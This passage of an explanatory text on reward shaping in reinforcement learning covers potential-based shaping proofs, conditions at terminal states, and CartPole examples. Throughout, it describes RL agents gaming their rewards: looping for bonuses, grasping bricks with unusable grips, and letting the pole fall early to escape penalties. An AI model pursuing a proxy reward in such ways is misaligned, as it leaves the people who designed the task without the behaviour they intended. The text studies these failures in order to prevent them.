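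Popov and colleagues also mention a subtler failure. Sometimes the arm picked up the brick properly, but with a grip that made stacking impossible. The measurement was accurate this time, because the arm had achieved the subgoal. But the subgoal was only valuable as preparation for stacking, and the arm got the same reward whether or not its grip allowed that.

These robot and game examples are between nine and twenty-eight years old, but similar problems still occur. In 2025, Wakabayashi, Yamazaki and Ohara reported that simulated football agents cluster around the ball or shoot too early. They attribute this partly to reward functions that always give large rewards for certain actions, such as scoring. They want the agents to behave like human players, so even scoring is only a proxy for their aim. This is a weaker example of shaping than the soccer robot, because scoring is normally the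 task itself.

Better learning algorithms don't necessarily make these problems less common. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a small mistake in the reward, where a poorer one would learn something closer to the intended behaviour. The grid experiment shows a simple form of this, since the agent got worse at the task as it got better at earning the reward.

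### Is careful weighting enough?

The problem is partly that these designers chose bad numbers. A large enough reward for reaching the goal can make finishing the best behaviour, even when the agent can collect smaller rewards on the way. The corridor is simple enough that we can calculate how large that reward must be.

Return to the bonus of 1 for each step toward the goal, with no penalty for going back, and let the goal be worth G. An agent in cell 3 can finish and collect G + 1. Otherwise, it can step back to cell 2 and alternate forever, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²), because its first bonus comes one move later. Finishing is therefore at least as good when

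G ≥ γ/(1 − γ²) − 1

| Discount factor | Goal reward needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.95 | 8.7 |
| 0.99 | 48.7 |
| 0.999 | 498.7 |

The goal reward of 10 is thus large enough when γ is 0.9 or 0.95, but only about a fifth of what the designer needs when γ is 0.99. The length of the corridor doesn't matter, because the decisive choice is always the one next to the goal. A designer might test the reward at γ = 0.9, see the agent walk straight to the goal, and later raise γ to help it plan further ahead. That would change the best policy, even though the reward function stayed the same.

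Without discounting, no goal reward is large enough to make the direct walk best. Suppose episodes last up to 100 moves and the agent knows how many are left. It can spend 96 moves going back and forth, collecting 48 extra bonuses, and still reach the goal on the last move. It receives the goal reward G either way, so increasing G doesn't change which route earns more.

The required weight also depends on details of the environment unrelated to the bonus. In the earlier task, the agent must make 20 correct moves in a row, and a wrong move sends it back to the start. If it earns 1 for each advance, it can advance 19 places, make a deliberate mistake and start again, earning 19 bonuses every 20 moves. At γ = 0.99, the goal has to be worth about 93.5 to prevent this. With a goal reward of 10, the bonus that made learning so fast would therefore have produced the wrong final policy.

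The goal must also be worth more when reaching it is risky. Suppose the last step in the corridor succeeds only half the time, and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. The goal then has to be worth 98.5 instead of 48.7. To set the weight in advance, a designer needs to know how reliably a good agent could finish, which is often what the designer is training the agent to find out.

Reducing the bonus is sometimes easier than increasing the reward at the goal. In a 2016 talk on the paper by Ng and colleagues, Toryn Klassen used an undiscounted task with a penalty of 1 for every step and a reward of 100 at the goal. If each step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, the agent can gain reward by going back and forth, because a step forward adds 2 and a step back subtracts only 1. With any bonus below 2, each round trip would reduce the total reward. The designer can check this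 without knowing how far away the goal is, but only in a task with a penalty for every step.

Engineers can evidently find reward weights that work. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping rewards with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same. But successful robots are a biased sample, which leaves out any earlier versions that circled, stalled or fell over. Parr also accepts that a designer could balance the rewards in the bicycle problem, but calls this "tricky in practice".

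The corridor calculation was easy because the corridor has only a few possible loops, and it is obvious which one brings the most reward. For the bicycle, Randløv and Alstrøm would have had to work out in advance that a stable circle existed and how much reward it could bring. Changing the weights also can't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. Reducing the reward for grasping would have made flipping the brick less rewarding, but it would have weakened the incentive to grasp by the same amount. In CoastRunners, OpenAI couldn't have increased the reward for progress around the course, because the score didn't reward progress directly. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations instead, or adding a small amount of human feedback.

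Loops, at least, can be fixed more directly by making the agent lose on the way back what it gained on the way forward. With the original penalty of 1 for a step away from the goal, stepping back and forth forever in the corridor earns only about 0.5 at γ = 0.99, compared with 13.6 for walking to the goal. Potential-based shaping generalises this idea.

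## Which graded rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, as an estimate of how good the state is. At each step the agent receives the change in potential, with the new potential discounted:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding this F to any task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if Φ is a bad estimate that points the agent the wrong way. For this to hold, γ must be the agent's own discount factor, the potentials must be bounded, and states where an episode ends need special treatment.

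In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so that cells 0 to 4 have potentials of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards are:

| Cell | Step right | Step left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 0.04 (bumps the wall) |
| 1 | 1.02 | −0.96 |
| 2 | 1.01 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.98 |

On the direct walk, the discounted shaping rewards add up to exactly 4. An agent that steps back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever gains 1.03 on each step forward and loses 0.96 on the step back. With discounting, each round trip is worth about 0.08 at its start, and all the trips together also total 4. An agent that bumps the wall forever collects 0.04 per step, for a discounted total of 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4. The totals differ only because the direct walk reaches the goal reward, which adds about 9.7 and brings its total to about 13.7, compared with 4 for the endless policies.

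### Adding up the shaping rewards

The equal totals follow from a short calculation. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to the potential of every later state except the last. After N steps, the sum is

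γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term, because Φ is bounded. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which is 4 in the corridor. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy and doesn't change their ranking.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the analogy with physics behind the word "potential". The energy needed to move an object against gravity depends on its starting and final heights, not the route between them. In the paper's version of calculus, F is the gradient of Φ with a discount factor built in.

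The distance-based shaping reward in the earlier corridor examples leaves out the γ in the formula, and Parr notes that practitioners sometimes do the same. This is safe when γ = 1. Otherwise, an agent can collect extra reward by gaining potential early and losing it late. With γ = 0.99, if it moves from a potential of 0 to a potential of 10 and returns a hundred steps later, the gain is worth 10 and the discounted loss only 3.7. If the formula includes γ, the agent also loses 0.1 for every step it waits at the higher potential, and the round trip earns a total discounted shaping reward of zero.

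### A proof through the Bellman equation

Another proof compares actions instead of whole episodes. Let Q*(s, a) be the true value that Q-learning estimates for action a in state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which E averages over the states the action may lead to:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average. Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can go inside the maximum:

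Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Now write Q′(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with reward R + F. It has only one solution when γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, so Q′ must give the optimal values in the shaped task. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the same. In cell 2, for example, where Φ is −2, shaping raises the value of going right from 9.90 to 11.90 and the value of going left from 9.70 to 11.70.

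Ng and colleagues also showed that the same identity holds for any fixed policy. A policy whose return is 0.5 below the best under R + F is therefore also 0.5 below the best under R. This matters because a trained agent is usually only close to optimal.

But the identity also means that potential-based shaping can't widen the action gap between the best action and the alternatives. In the earlier example with a goal 20 cells away, shaping widened the gap only because F left out γ. With the exact formula, the gap stays at 0.135. Potential-based shaping helps an agent by improving its estimates early in training, before it has learned the true values.

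### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full. For any set of states and actions, any discount factor, and any shaping reward F that no choice of Φ can produce, there are transition probabilities and a task reward R for which no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R.

A result from Jenner and colleagues suggests how to build a case where adding a graded reward F changes the best behaviour. They show that if every endless route from a given state earns the same total of F, then F must be potential-based. If F is not potential-based, it must therefore earn different totals on two routes from the same state, say 5 on route A and 3 on route B. We can then choose an environment where the agent can take either route, and a task reward that is worth 1 more on route B. Route B is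 best for the task, but adding F puts route A ahead by 1.

In this argument, F is given first and the environment is then chosen so that F changes the best policy. The converse therefore doesn't imply that a shaping reward that isn't potential-based does harm in every environment. The earlier bonus for each step toward the goal isn't potential-based, because it has no penalty for going back. At γ = 0.99, it still leaves the best policy in the corridor unchanged if the goal reward is large enough. A designer who knows enough about the task can use such a bonus safely.

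A designer who knows only which moves are impossible, such as jumps between distant cells in a grid, usually still can't rely on other forms of graded reward. Jenner and colleagues proved that the potential-based form is the only one that is safe for every task consistent with such knowledge. Their proof requires that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, the agent could have separate actions leading to them.

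A designer who knows the transition probabilities has more options. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example. If F has the same average for every action in every state, it can't change the best policy of an endless task, whatever form F takes. But the designer would have to tune this F to the transition probabilities, and if they changed, F might alter the best policy.

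Some newer methods correct novelty bonuses during training so that they leave the best behaviour unchanged. Bahrpeyma describes one, Generalized Reward Matching, that deducts every bonus by the end of the episode. Because later rewards are discounted, it must deduct slightly more than it gave. At γ = 0.99, for example, a bonus of 2 requires a deduction of about 2.21 ten steps later. The schedule of deductions also can't depend on future actions.

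Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, instead use the agent's own value estimates to correct the bonus, so that actions worse for the task don't rank above the best ones. According to Bahrpeyma, this kept the benefit of the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier potential-based corrections had done no better than exploration without shaping. The guarantee that the best actions stay on top assumes that training eventually settles on stable policies, which is harder to check than whether F has a potential.

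### States where an episode ends

The discounted sum of the shaping rewards over N steps is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends at step N, the first term doesn't vanish, and the agent may be able to influence it by choosing where to finish.

Grześ gives a counterexample with two goals, both one step from a state with potential 0. The first goal has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, reaching the first is worth 1000γ and reaching the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

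The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The last step then cancels any potential the agent has built up. Grześ recounts that researchers took several attempts to find this condition. Ng, Harada and Russell had required zero shaping reward for actions taken in the goal state, but the agent takes no actions there, so this put no limit on the goal's potential. Grześ's doctoral thesis then proposed giving no shaping reward for the step into the goal. That moves the problem back one step, because the state just before the goal can also have a misleading potential.

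Shaping can change the best policy even when there is only one goal. Suppose the designer of the corridor subtracts 20 from every potential, including the goal's. The slope is unchanged, but each shaping reward rises by 0.2. Bumping the wall forever now earns 24 and the direct walk only about 14.5, so the best policy never finishes. If the goal's potential stays at 0, the direct walk earns about 33.7 and is best again. Adding a constant to every reward mattered in the earlier example, where the agent could end the episode, for the same reason. A constant reward corresponds to a potential that is the same everywhere, and it breaks the rule if the final state has that potential too.

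The condition also applies when the training program cuts an episode off at a time limit. The final state then needs a potential of zero, though Grześ notes that the same state can keep its usual potential in other episodes.

In the earlier REINFORCE example, the corridor agent had four moves per episode and no discounting. If the potential is zero at the cut-off, all sixteen sequences of moves earn exactly 4 in shaping rewards, so an estimator that weights every action by the whole episode's return learns nothing from them. Shaping helped in the earlier calculation because the total included the potential of the final cell, which was higher when the agent finished closer to the goal. An algorithm that estimates the values of individual states can still use the shaping rewards from each step.

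### Why the optimal value function is the ideal potential

The designer can choose almost any Φ under the guarantee, but some choices help much more than others. Ng and colleagues suggested a Φ that approximates the optimal value function V*(s). If Φ equals V*, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is V*(s) − V*(s) = 0. The agent can then identify the best action from the average immediate shaped reward alone.

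In the corridor with γ = 0.99, V* is about 9.70, 9.80, 9.90 and 10 in cells 0 to 3, and 0 at the goal. If these values are used as potentials, every step right gives a total reward of 0, including the last step, where the goal reward of 10 cancels the drop in potential from 10 to 0. Going left from cell 2 gives −0.20, and bumping into the wall gives −0.10. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward therefore goes right in every cell.

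Parr makes the same point about value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state of a known environment. If Φ equals V* and the values start at zero, value iteration finishes after one pass. A designer who knew V* exactly would have little reason to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate.

Ng and colleagues tested such estimates in a square grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step costs 1 and there is no discounting. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal therefore gets about 0.8 cells closer per move, which suggests the potential

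Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

The Manhattan distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal. In a 10 × 10 grid, the start is 18 steps away, so Φ₀ estimates a total penalty of 22.5. The experiments also tested half of Φ₀, a deliberately poorer estimate.

A calculation shows how much the potentials change what the agent experiences. Away from the walls, if random moves are equally likely in all four directions, a choice of direction brings these average rewards:

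| Potential | Choosing a direction toward the goal | Choosing a direction away from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Half of Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the agent can't tell these choices apart until information about the goal has spread back to its position. With Φ₀, good moves earn zero reward on average, as they would with the ideal potential. Half of Φ₀ still favours the right directions, but only half as strongly, and the agent has more left to learn.

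In a second experiment, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If t is an estimate of the steps needed for the whole task and n is the number of flags collected so far, the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The potential is −0.9t at the start, and each flag raises it by 0.2t. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate. They report that potentials based on distances and subgoals can reduce learning time substantially. The experiments used small grids whose layout made good estimates easy to write, so they are weaker evidence about tasks where the designer has only a vague idea of V*.

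### Starting values instead of rewards

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a fixed potential has the same effect on Q-learning as a different set of starting values. Given identical experiences, a shaped agent that starts with all its estimates at 0 and receives F learns the same way as an unshaped agent that receives no F but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s.

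Q-learning changes an estimate by a fraction of its current error. If Q is the shaped agent's table of estimates, its error after a step is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose that the unshaped agent's estimates have so far equalled Q + Φ. Its error is then

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can be taken out of the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the difference between their tables, which was Φ at the start, remains Φ throughout training.

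Suppose both agents step right from cell 0 in the corridor, with γ = 0.99, and completely replace their old estimates. The shaped agent's estimate rises from 0 to 1.03 and the unshaped agent's from −4 to −2.97, an increase of 1.03 for both.

The agents also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between the actions' estimated values. This covers always picking the action with the highest estimate, picking that action except for occasional random moves, and the common "softmax" rule, which gives actions with higher estimates higher probabilities. Wiewiora extends the result to related algorithms such as Sarsa, which updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next.

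A misleading potential can't change what Q-learning eventually learns, because the potential is only a first guess at the values. The agent corrects that guess through experience, provided that it keeps trying every action. But a bad guess can take a long time to correct. Wiewiora cites Koenig and Simmons's finding that starting values below the true ones can make the search for a goal exponentially long.

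For a task with a small table of states, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values instead of shaping the reward. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous and there is no table to fill in. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence between shaping and setting starting values doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

### Potentials that change during training

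A designer may want to improve Φ as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrives in s, and t′ is the time it arrives in s′. The potentials cancel as before, leaving −Φ(s₀, t₀). If a state's potential is 5 when the agent arrives and 8 when it leaves, the shaping reward has to subtract the 5 it added. If it subtracted 8, the agent would lose 3 for passing through the state, which could change the best route.

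Bahrpeyma points out that this mistake is easy to make in systems that store past steps and reuse them for learning, because a program may combine an old departure value with a new arrival value. Recomputing both with the latest potential avoids the mismatch, but the shaped task the agent trains on then changes whenever the potential does.

Laud had argued that the potential must settle before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point for each step and received 100 at the goal. In one version, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. Neither potential settled, but over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the agents still learned the 41-step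 route. They learned it more slowly than agents without shaping, as one would expect with random or misleading potentials.

Wiewiora's equivalence applies only to a fixed potential Φ, because starting values contain no information about later changes to Φ and so cannot reproduce their effect.

With several agents, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the set of *Nash equilibria*, which are combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. But it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a game where one agent chooses between a safe reward of 5 and a gamble. In the gamble, both agents receive 10 if they then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents reached the best outcome less than 10% of the time. Potentials that changed randomly made them reach it more often, and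 the agents never settled on mismatched actions.

Grześ showed that in a similar game, a large enough potential on the mismatched outcome would make it a new equilibrium if the game ended there. Setting the final potentials to zero prevents this too.

### Potentials for actions

Advice often concerns actions, such as "go right in cell 2", and a potential over states can express it only indirectly. A potential Φ(s, a) can express it directly, with the shaping reward

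F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The optimal value of an action in the shaped task is now Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a). The amount subtracted depends on the action, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions in the same state. In cell 2, going right is worth 9.90 and going left 9.70. If the designer gives going right a potential of 5 and going left a potential of 0, the shaped values are 4.90 and 9.70. An agent that doesn't add the potentials back will go left, even though going right is better and the designer favoured it.

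Later work applied this correction wrongly. Harutyunyan and colleagues, whose grid agent learned to go round in loops, proposed turning any bonus into a changing potential over actions, learned during training. They argued that if the potential started at zero, the agent had nothing to add back. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this was an error, because the agent has to add back the current potential at each step, and that potential is no longer zero once learning begins.

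One test of the method used a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3 and a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can collect about 1.10 in bonuses by stepping away and back forever, slightly more than the reward for reaching the goal. With the original method, the agent never learned the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed this, but the corrected agent learned more slowly than an unshaped one, even when the advice was good.

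Behboudian and colleagues then proposed leaving the reward unchanged. Their agent learns the value of the advice separately and uses it when choosing actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training. In the small grid, the agent learned the shortest route despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unshaped agent in both a 20 × 20 grid and CartPole. However, in the small grid they set the influence of bad advice to end after 5 episodes and that of good advice after 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good would have to guess how quickly to reduce the weight.

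## What does balancing a pole on a cart show?

An agent can learn to keep a pole upright on a cart without a graded reward, because a flat reward of 1 per step gives higher returns to agents that keep the pole up longer. In experiments, grading helps most clearly when the agent must swing the pole up from a hanging position, which is harder to learn from ungraded rewards. The task is also simple enough to work out exactly how a reward for the pole's angle can go wrong.

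*Cart Pole*, a documentation page for the widely used software library Gymnasium, specifies the standard version, CartPole-v1. At each step, the agent observes the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole, then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. All four values start at random between −0.05 and 0.05, which puts the pole within about 3 degrees of vertical. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, or 500 steps have passed.

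The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step, including the last. In their 1983 version, Barto, Sutton and Anderson gave 0 until a failure and −1 at the failure. Gymnasium still offers this scheme as an option. A graded reward could be 1 − lean/12, where lean is the pole's angle from vertical in degrees, in either direction.

| Reward | 0° | 3° | 6° | 11° | At a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
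| Standard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Graded | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.08 | About 0 |

### Learning from the length of an episode

The standard reward is the same at every step, but the undiscounted return equals the number of steps in the episode. Suppose an untrained agent fails after 20 steps in one episode and after 60 in another. A policy-gradient algorithm that subtracts the average return gets −20 and +20, so the agent learns from both failures by making the actions in the longer episode more likely and those in the shorter one less likely.

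An algorithm that estimates values learns graded values for states that earn the same reward. With γ = 0.99, a state one step from the end of the episode is worth 1, a state two steps from the end is worth 1.99, and a state from which the agent can balance the pole forever is worth 100. A pole at 11 degrees and falling therefore gets a low value, even though it earns the same reward as a vertical one. The 1983 program worked similarly. One part learned from the failure signal to evaluate every step, and another used those evaluations to choose actions.

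The original reward depends on discounting to do this. An agent that falls at step T has a return of −γ^(T−1), which at γ = 0.99 is −0.83 for a fall at step 20 and −0.14 for a fall at step 200. Without discounting, both falls return −1, so a batch of episodes that all end in falls gives the agent no reason to prefer the longer ones. With discounting, the two rewards are closely related. For any episode that ends in a failure or never ends,

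standard return = (1 + γ × original return) / (1 − γ)

so both rewards rank such episodes in the same order.

### An upright pole on a drifting cart

The graded reward gives the agent more immediate feedback, since moving the pole from 6 degrees to 3 raises the reward by 0.25. But the reward depends only on the pole's angle, so for an equally upright pole the agent gets the same reward whether the cart is in the centre of the track or about to run off it.

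The agent can still learn to stay on the track, because running off ends the episode and forfeits all later rewards. However, grading by angle means the agent earns less reward while it corrects a drift. Suppose the pole is vertical and the cart is drifting at 0.3 units per second. CartPole runs at 50 steps per simulated second, so the cart will reach the edge after about 400 steps. To slow the cart without dropping the pole, the agent has to let the pole lean away from the direction of travel. A lean of 2 degrees for about 45 steps is roughly enough.

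Each of those steps earns 1/6 less than a step with a vertical pole, for a total discounted loss of about 6 at γ = 0.99. If the cart ran off the track, the agent would lose only rewards at least 400 steps away, which discounting reduces to a total of at most 1.8. The agent therefore does better by letting the cart drift and correcting later, when the edge is closer. The standard reward gives it no reason to wait, because leaning the pole doesn't reduce that reward. Waiting may be harmless in a simulation without random disturbances, but it leaves a real cart with less room for error.

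Drift can also be a problem when the reward does depend on position. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) removed the rules that end an episode in CartPole. Their agent earned a reward of 1 at each step when the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole was within 12 degrees of vertical. If the pole fell, the agent had to swing it up again. In most trials without shaping, the agent failed to learn to keep the cart in range.

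Jiang and colleagues then added a potential that favoured actions predicted to keep the cart in range, and the agent learned much better. The potential still helped when they wrongly set the range to 2 units instead of 2.4. They also tried blocking any action that would take the cart out of range. With the wrong range, blocking did worse than shaping because the agent couldn't learn to ignore the mistake.

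### When falling early pays

A designer might treat the lean as an error and give a reward of −lean/12 at each step. This reward has the same slope as the graded reward, but it is never positive. If falling carries no extra penalty, an agent can avoid further penalties by letting the pole fall, which ends the episode.

| Reward | Holding a 3° lean for 500 steps | Falling within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
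| Standard | 500 | At most 10 |
| Graded, 1 − lean/12 | 375 | At most 10 |
| Penalty, −lean/12 | −125 | About −10 at worst |

Discounting doesn't remove the incentive to fall quickly. At γ = 0.99, holding a steady 3-degree lean has a return of about −24.8, while falling within ten steps still has a return above −10.

A perfectly vertical pole would incur no penalty, so falling isn't necessarily the best possible behaviour. But without discounting, an agent that balances for 500 steps has to keep its average lean below 0.24 degrees to get a return above −10. An agent early in training is far less precise. As it learns to balance for longer, its return gets worse, so training pushes it back toward falling.

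The designer can fix this by adding 1 to every reward, which turns the penalty back into the graded reward. An extra penalty for falling also works if it is large enough. Without discounting, it must exceed 115 to make the steady 3-degree lean better than a ten-step fall that would otherwise have a total reward of −10. For an agent that can only hold the pole at 6 degrees, it must exceed 240. A small penalty such as −1 would make almost no difference.

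### A potential for the pole's angle

The designer can also keep the standard reward of 1 per step and add a potential-based shaping reward, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Let Φ be −lean/12, and let γ be 0.99. If the pole moves from 6 degrees to 5, the shaping reward is

0.99 × (−5/12) − (−6/12) = 0.0875

and if it then moves back to 6 degrees, the shaping reward is

0.99 × (−6/12) − (−5/12) = −0.0783

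The round trip earns a total reward of 0.0875 − 0.99 × 0.0783, or about 0.01, discounted to the start. An agent that holds the pole at 6 degrees for both steps earns 0.005 per step, which comes to the same total. Rocking the pole back and forth therefore earns no more than holding it still.

The potential has to be zero where the episode ends, so an agent that lets the pole fall from 11 degrees receives a shaping reward of 0 − (−11/12), or about +0.92, on the last step. This only returns what the agent lost while the pole was tipping over, so it isn't a net reward for falling. The discounted shaping rewards in every complete episode add up to the starting lean divided by 12, whether the pole falls or not.

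A designer could avoid the odd-looking reward by using a potential of 1 − lean/12, which is already zero at 12 degrees. The program would still have to set the potential to zero when the cart runs off the track with its pole upright, or when the agent reaches the 500-step limit.

In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) tested two potentials of this general kind. One was minus the square of the pole's angle, and the other was minus the square of its angular speed. Their task was more forgiving than CartPole-v1, since the pole could lean up to 45 degrees and the cart didn't crash at the ends of the track. The only task reward was a penalty for dropping the pole, and the agent succeeded if it balanced the pole for 1,000 steps.

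They didn't know how large the potentials should be, so they trained five learners with each of the two potentials, multiplying it by 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and an eleventh learner without shaping. All eleven learned from the same experience, gathered by pushing the cart at random. Averaged over the five sizes, both potentials improved on the unshaped learner. The potential based on angle worked better than the one based on speed, probably because a fast-moving pole is in danger of falling if it is moving away from vertical but may be recovering if it is moving back.

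Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that shaping helped these learners by spreading information faster through the value estimates. It couldn't have helped by leading them to better states, because they had no influence on the pushes. Their explanation fits Wiewiora's finding that a fixed potential acts like a set of starting values, although that proof covers simpler algorithms.

The learners also voted on each action. The five angle learners did much better by voting than they did individually on average, and a vote of all eleven eventually did equally well. A designer could therefore use several rough potentials without first finding out which one works, but would have to train more learners.

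### A bonus for pushing toward the lean

If a pole leans to the right, pushing the cart to the right brings it back under the pole. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, gave an agent a bonus of 0.1 for each push in the direction the pole was leaning. The task reward was −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. They trained the agent with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, for 1.2 million steps and averaged the results over 20 runs.

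When the agent had only two pushes to choose from, it reached about 170 steps per episode without the bonus and nearly 200 with it. When it could choose the exact force, the bonus made little difference.

This bonus isn't potential-based, and it can add up to 20 in an episode, compared with a penalty of 1 for falling. Following it can also make the pole overshoot, because a pole swinging back quickly needs a push the other way before it reaches vertical. But an agent that drops the pole loses all its later bonuses, so it has a good reason to give up a bonus of 0.1 now and then to avoid that. The bonus therefore works partly as a reward for keeping the pole up. In CartPole, all policies that never drop the pole also earn the same task reward, so the agent can choose among them by bonus without doing any harm.

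Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an agent could learn how much to trust a bonus. They multiplied the bonus by a weight, initially 1, which a second neural network set for each state and action. Training alternated between improving the policy on the weighted reward and changing the weights so that the resulting policy would earn more task reward. In the version with adjustable force, two of their three methods raised the average weight to 1.5 and 1.8. The good bonus was a weak test of learning the weights, because a fixed weight of 1 already worked well.

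They then replaced the bonus with a penalty of 0.1 whenever the lean got smaller. This again makes falling early score better than balancing. An agent that balances for 200 steps has to reduce the lean on about half of them, so it loses about 10 in total, while an agent that falls immediately loses little more than 1. Agents that simply added the penalty to the task reward did badly throughout training.

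When the agent could adjust the force of its push, one method of learning the weights recovered to 130 steps per episode, and the other two came close to the roughly 180 steps that PPO had reached without shaping. When the agent could choose only between two pushes, those two methods did better than unshaped PPO. The average weights became negative, which turned the penalty for reducing the lean into a bonus. Agents that started with the finished weights learned much faster.

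However, a single learned weight for all states did better than the networks in both tests. The networks had an advantage only when the researchers made the bonus helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for a pole leaning left. The settings also relied on information a designer may not have. Hu and colleagues let the weights change 50 times as fast in the harmful test as in the helpful one because they knew the weights would have to change a lot.

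### Swinging up a real pole

In CartPole-v1, the pole starts close to upright. In the swing-up version, it starts hanging down, and the agent has to rock the cart to build up energy, catch the pole at the top and balance it. *NFQ2.0*, by Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, compares shaped and unshaped training on a physical cart built from standard industrial parts. The controller makes 20 decisions per second, and its commands take about a tenth of a second to have an effect.

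The algorithm minimises costs, which is equivalent to maximising rewards. Each step normally has a cost of 0.01. Near the centre of the track, the shaped cost falls smoothly from 0.01 with the pole hanging down to 0 with the pole upright. Running into either end of the track has a cost of 1 and ends the episode.

The penalty of 1 for crashing is meant to prevent the early-ending trap. With γ = 0.98, an agent that stays on the track forever without achieving anything incurs a total penalty of 0.01/(1 − 0.98), or 0.5, so it does better to continue than to crash. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for staying would rise to 1, the same as for crashing, and at γ = 0.999 it would be 10. The researchers raised γ to 0.999 late in one run. By then, the controller could swing the pole up in about 75 steps, for a penalty of 0.75 or less, and incur almost none afterwards, so crashing was still the worse option.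 An untrained agent with the same penalties and γ would have had a reason to crash.

For the comparison, they replaced the shaped cost with an unshaped one that was 0 inside a target area and 0.01 elsewhere on the working part of the track. They trained five controllers with each cost, and two more with the unshaped cost plus one recorded episode of a successful swing-up.

| | Shaped | Unshaped | Unshaped, with one demonstration |
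|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Episodes before the best policy | 93.2 | 161.5 | 89.5 |
| Steps to swing up and stay up | 66.2 | 68 | 63.5 |
| Average error while balancing | 1.56° | 2.20° | 1.53° |

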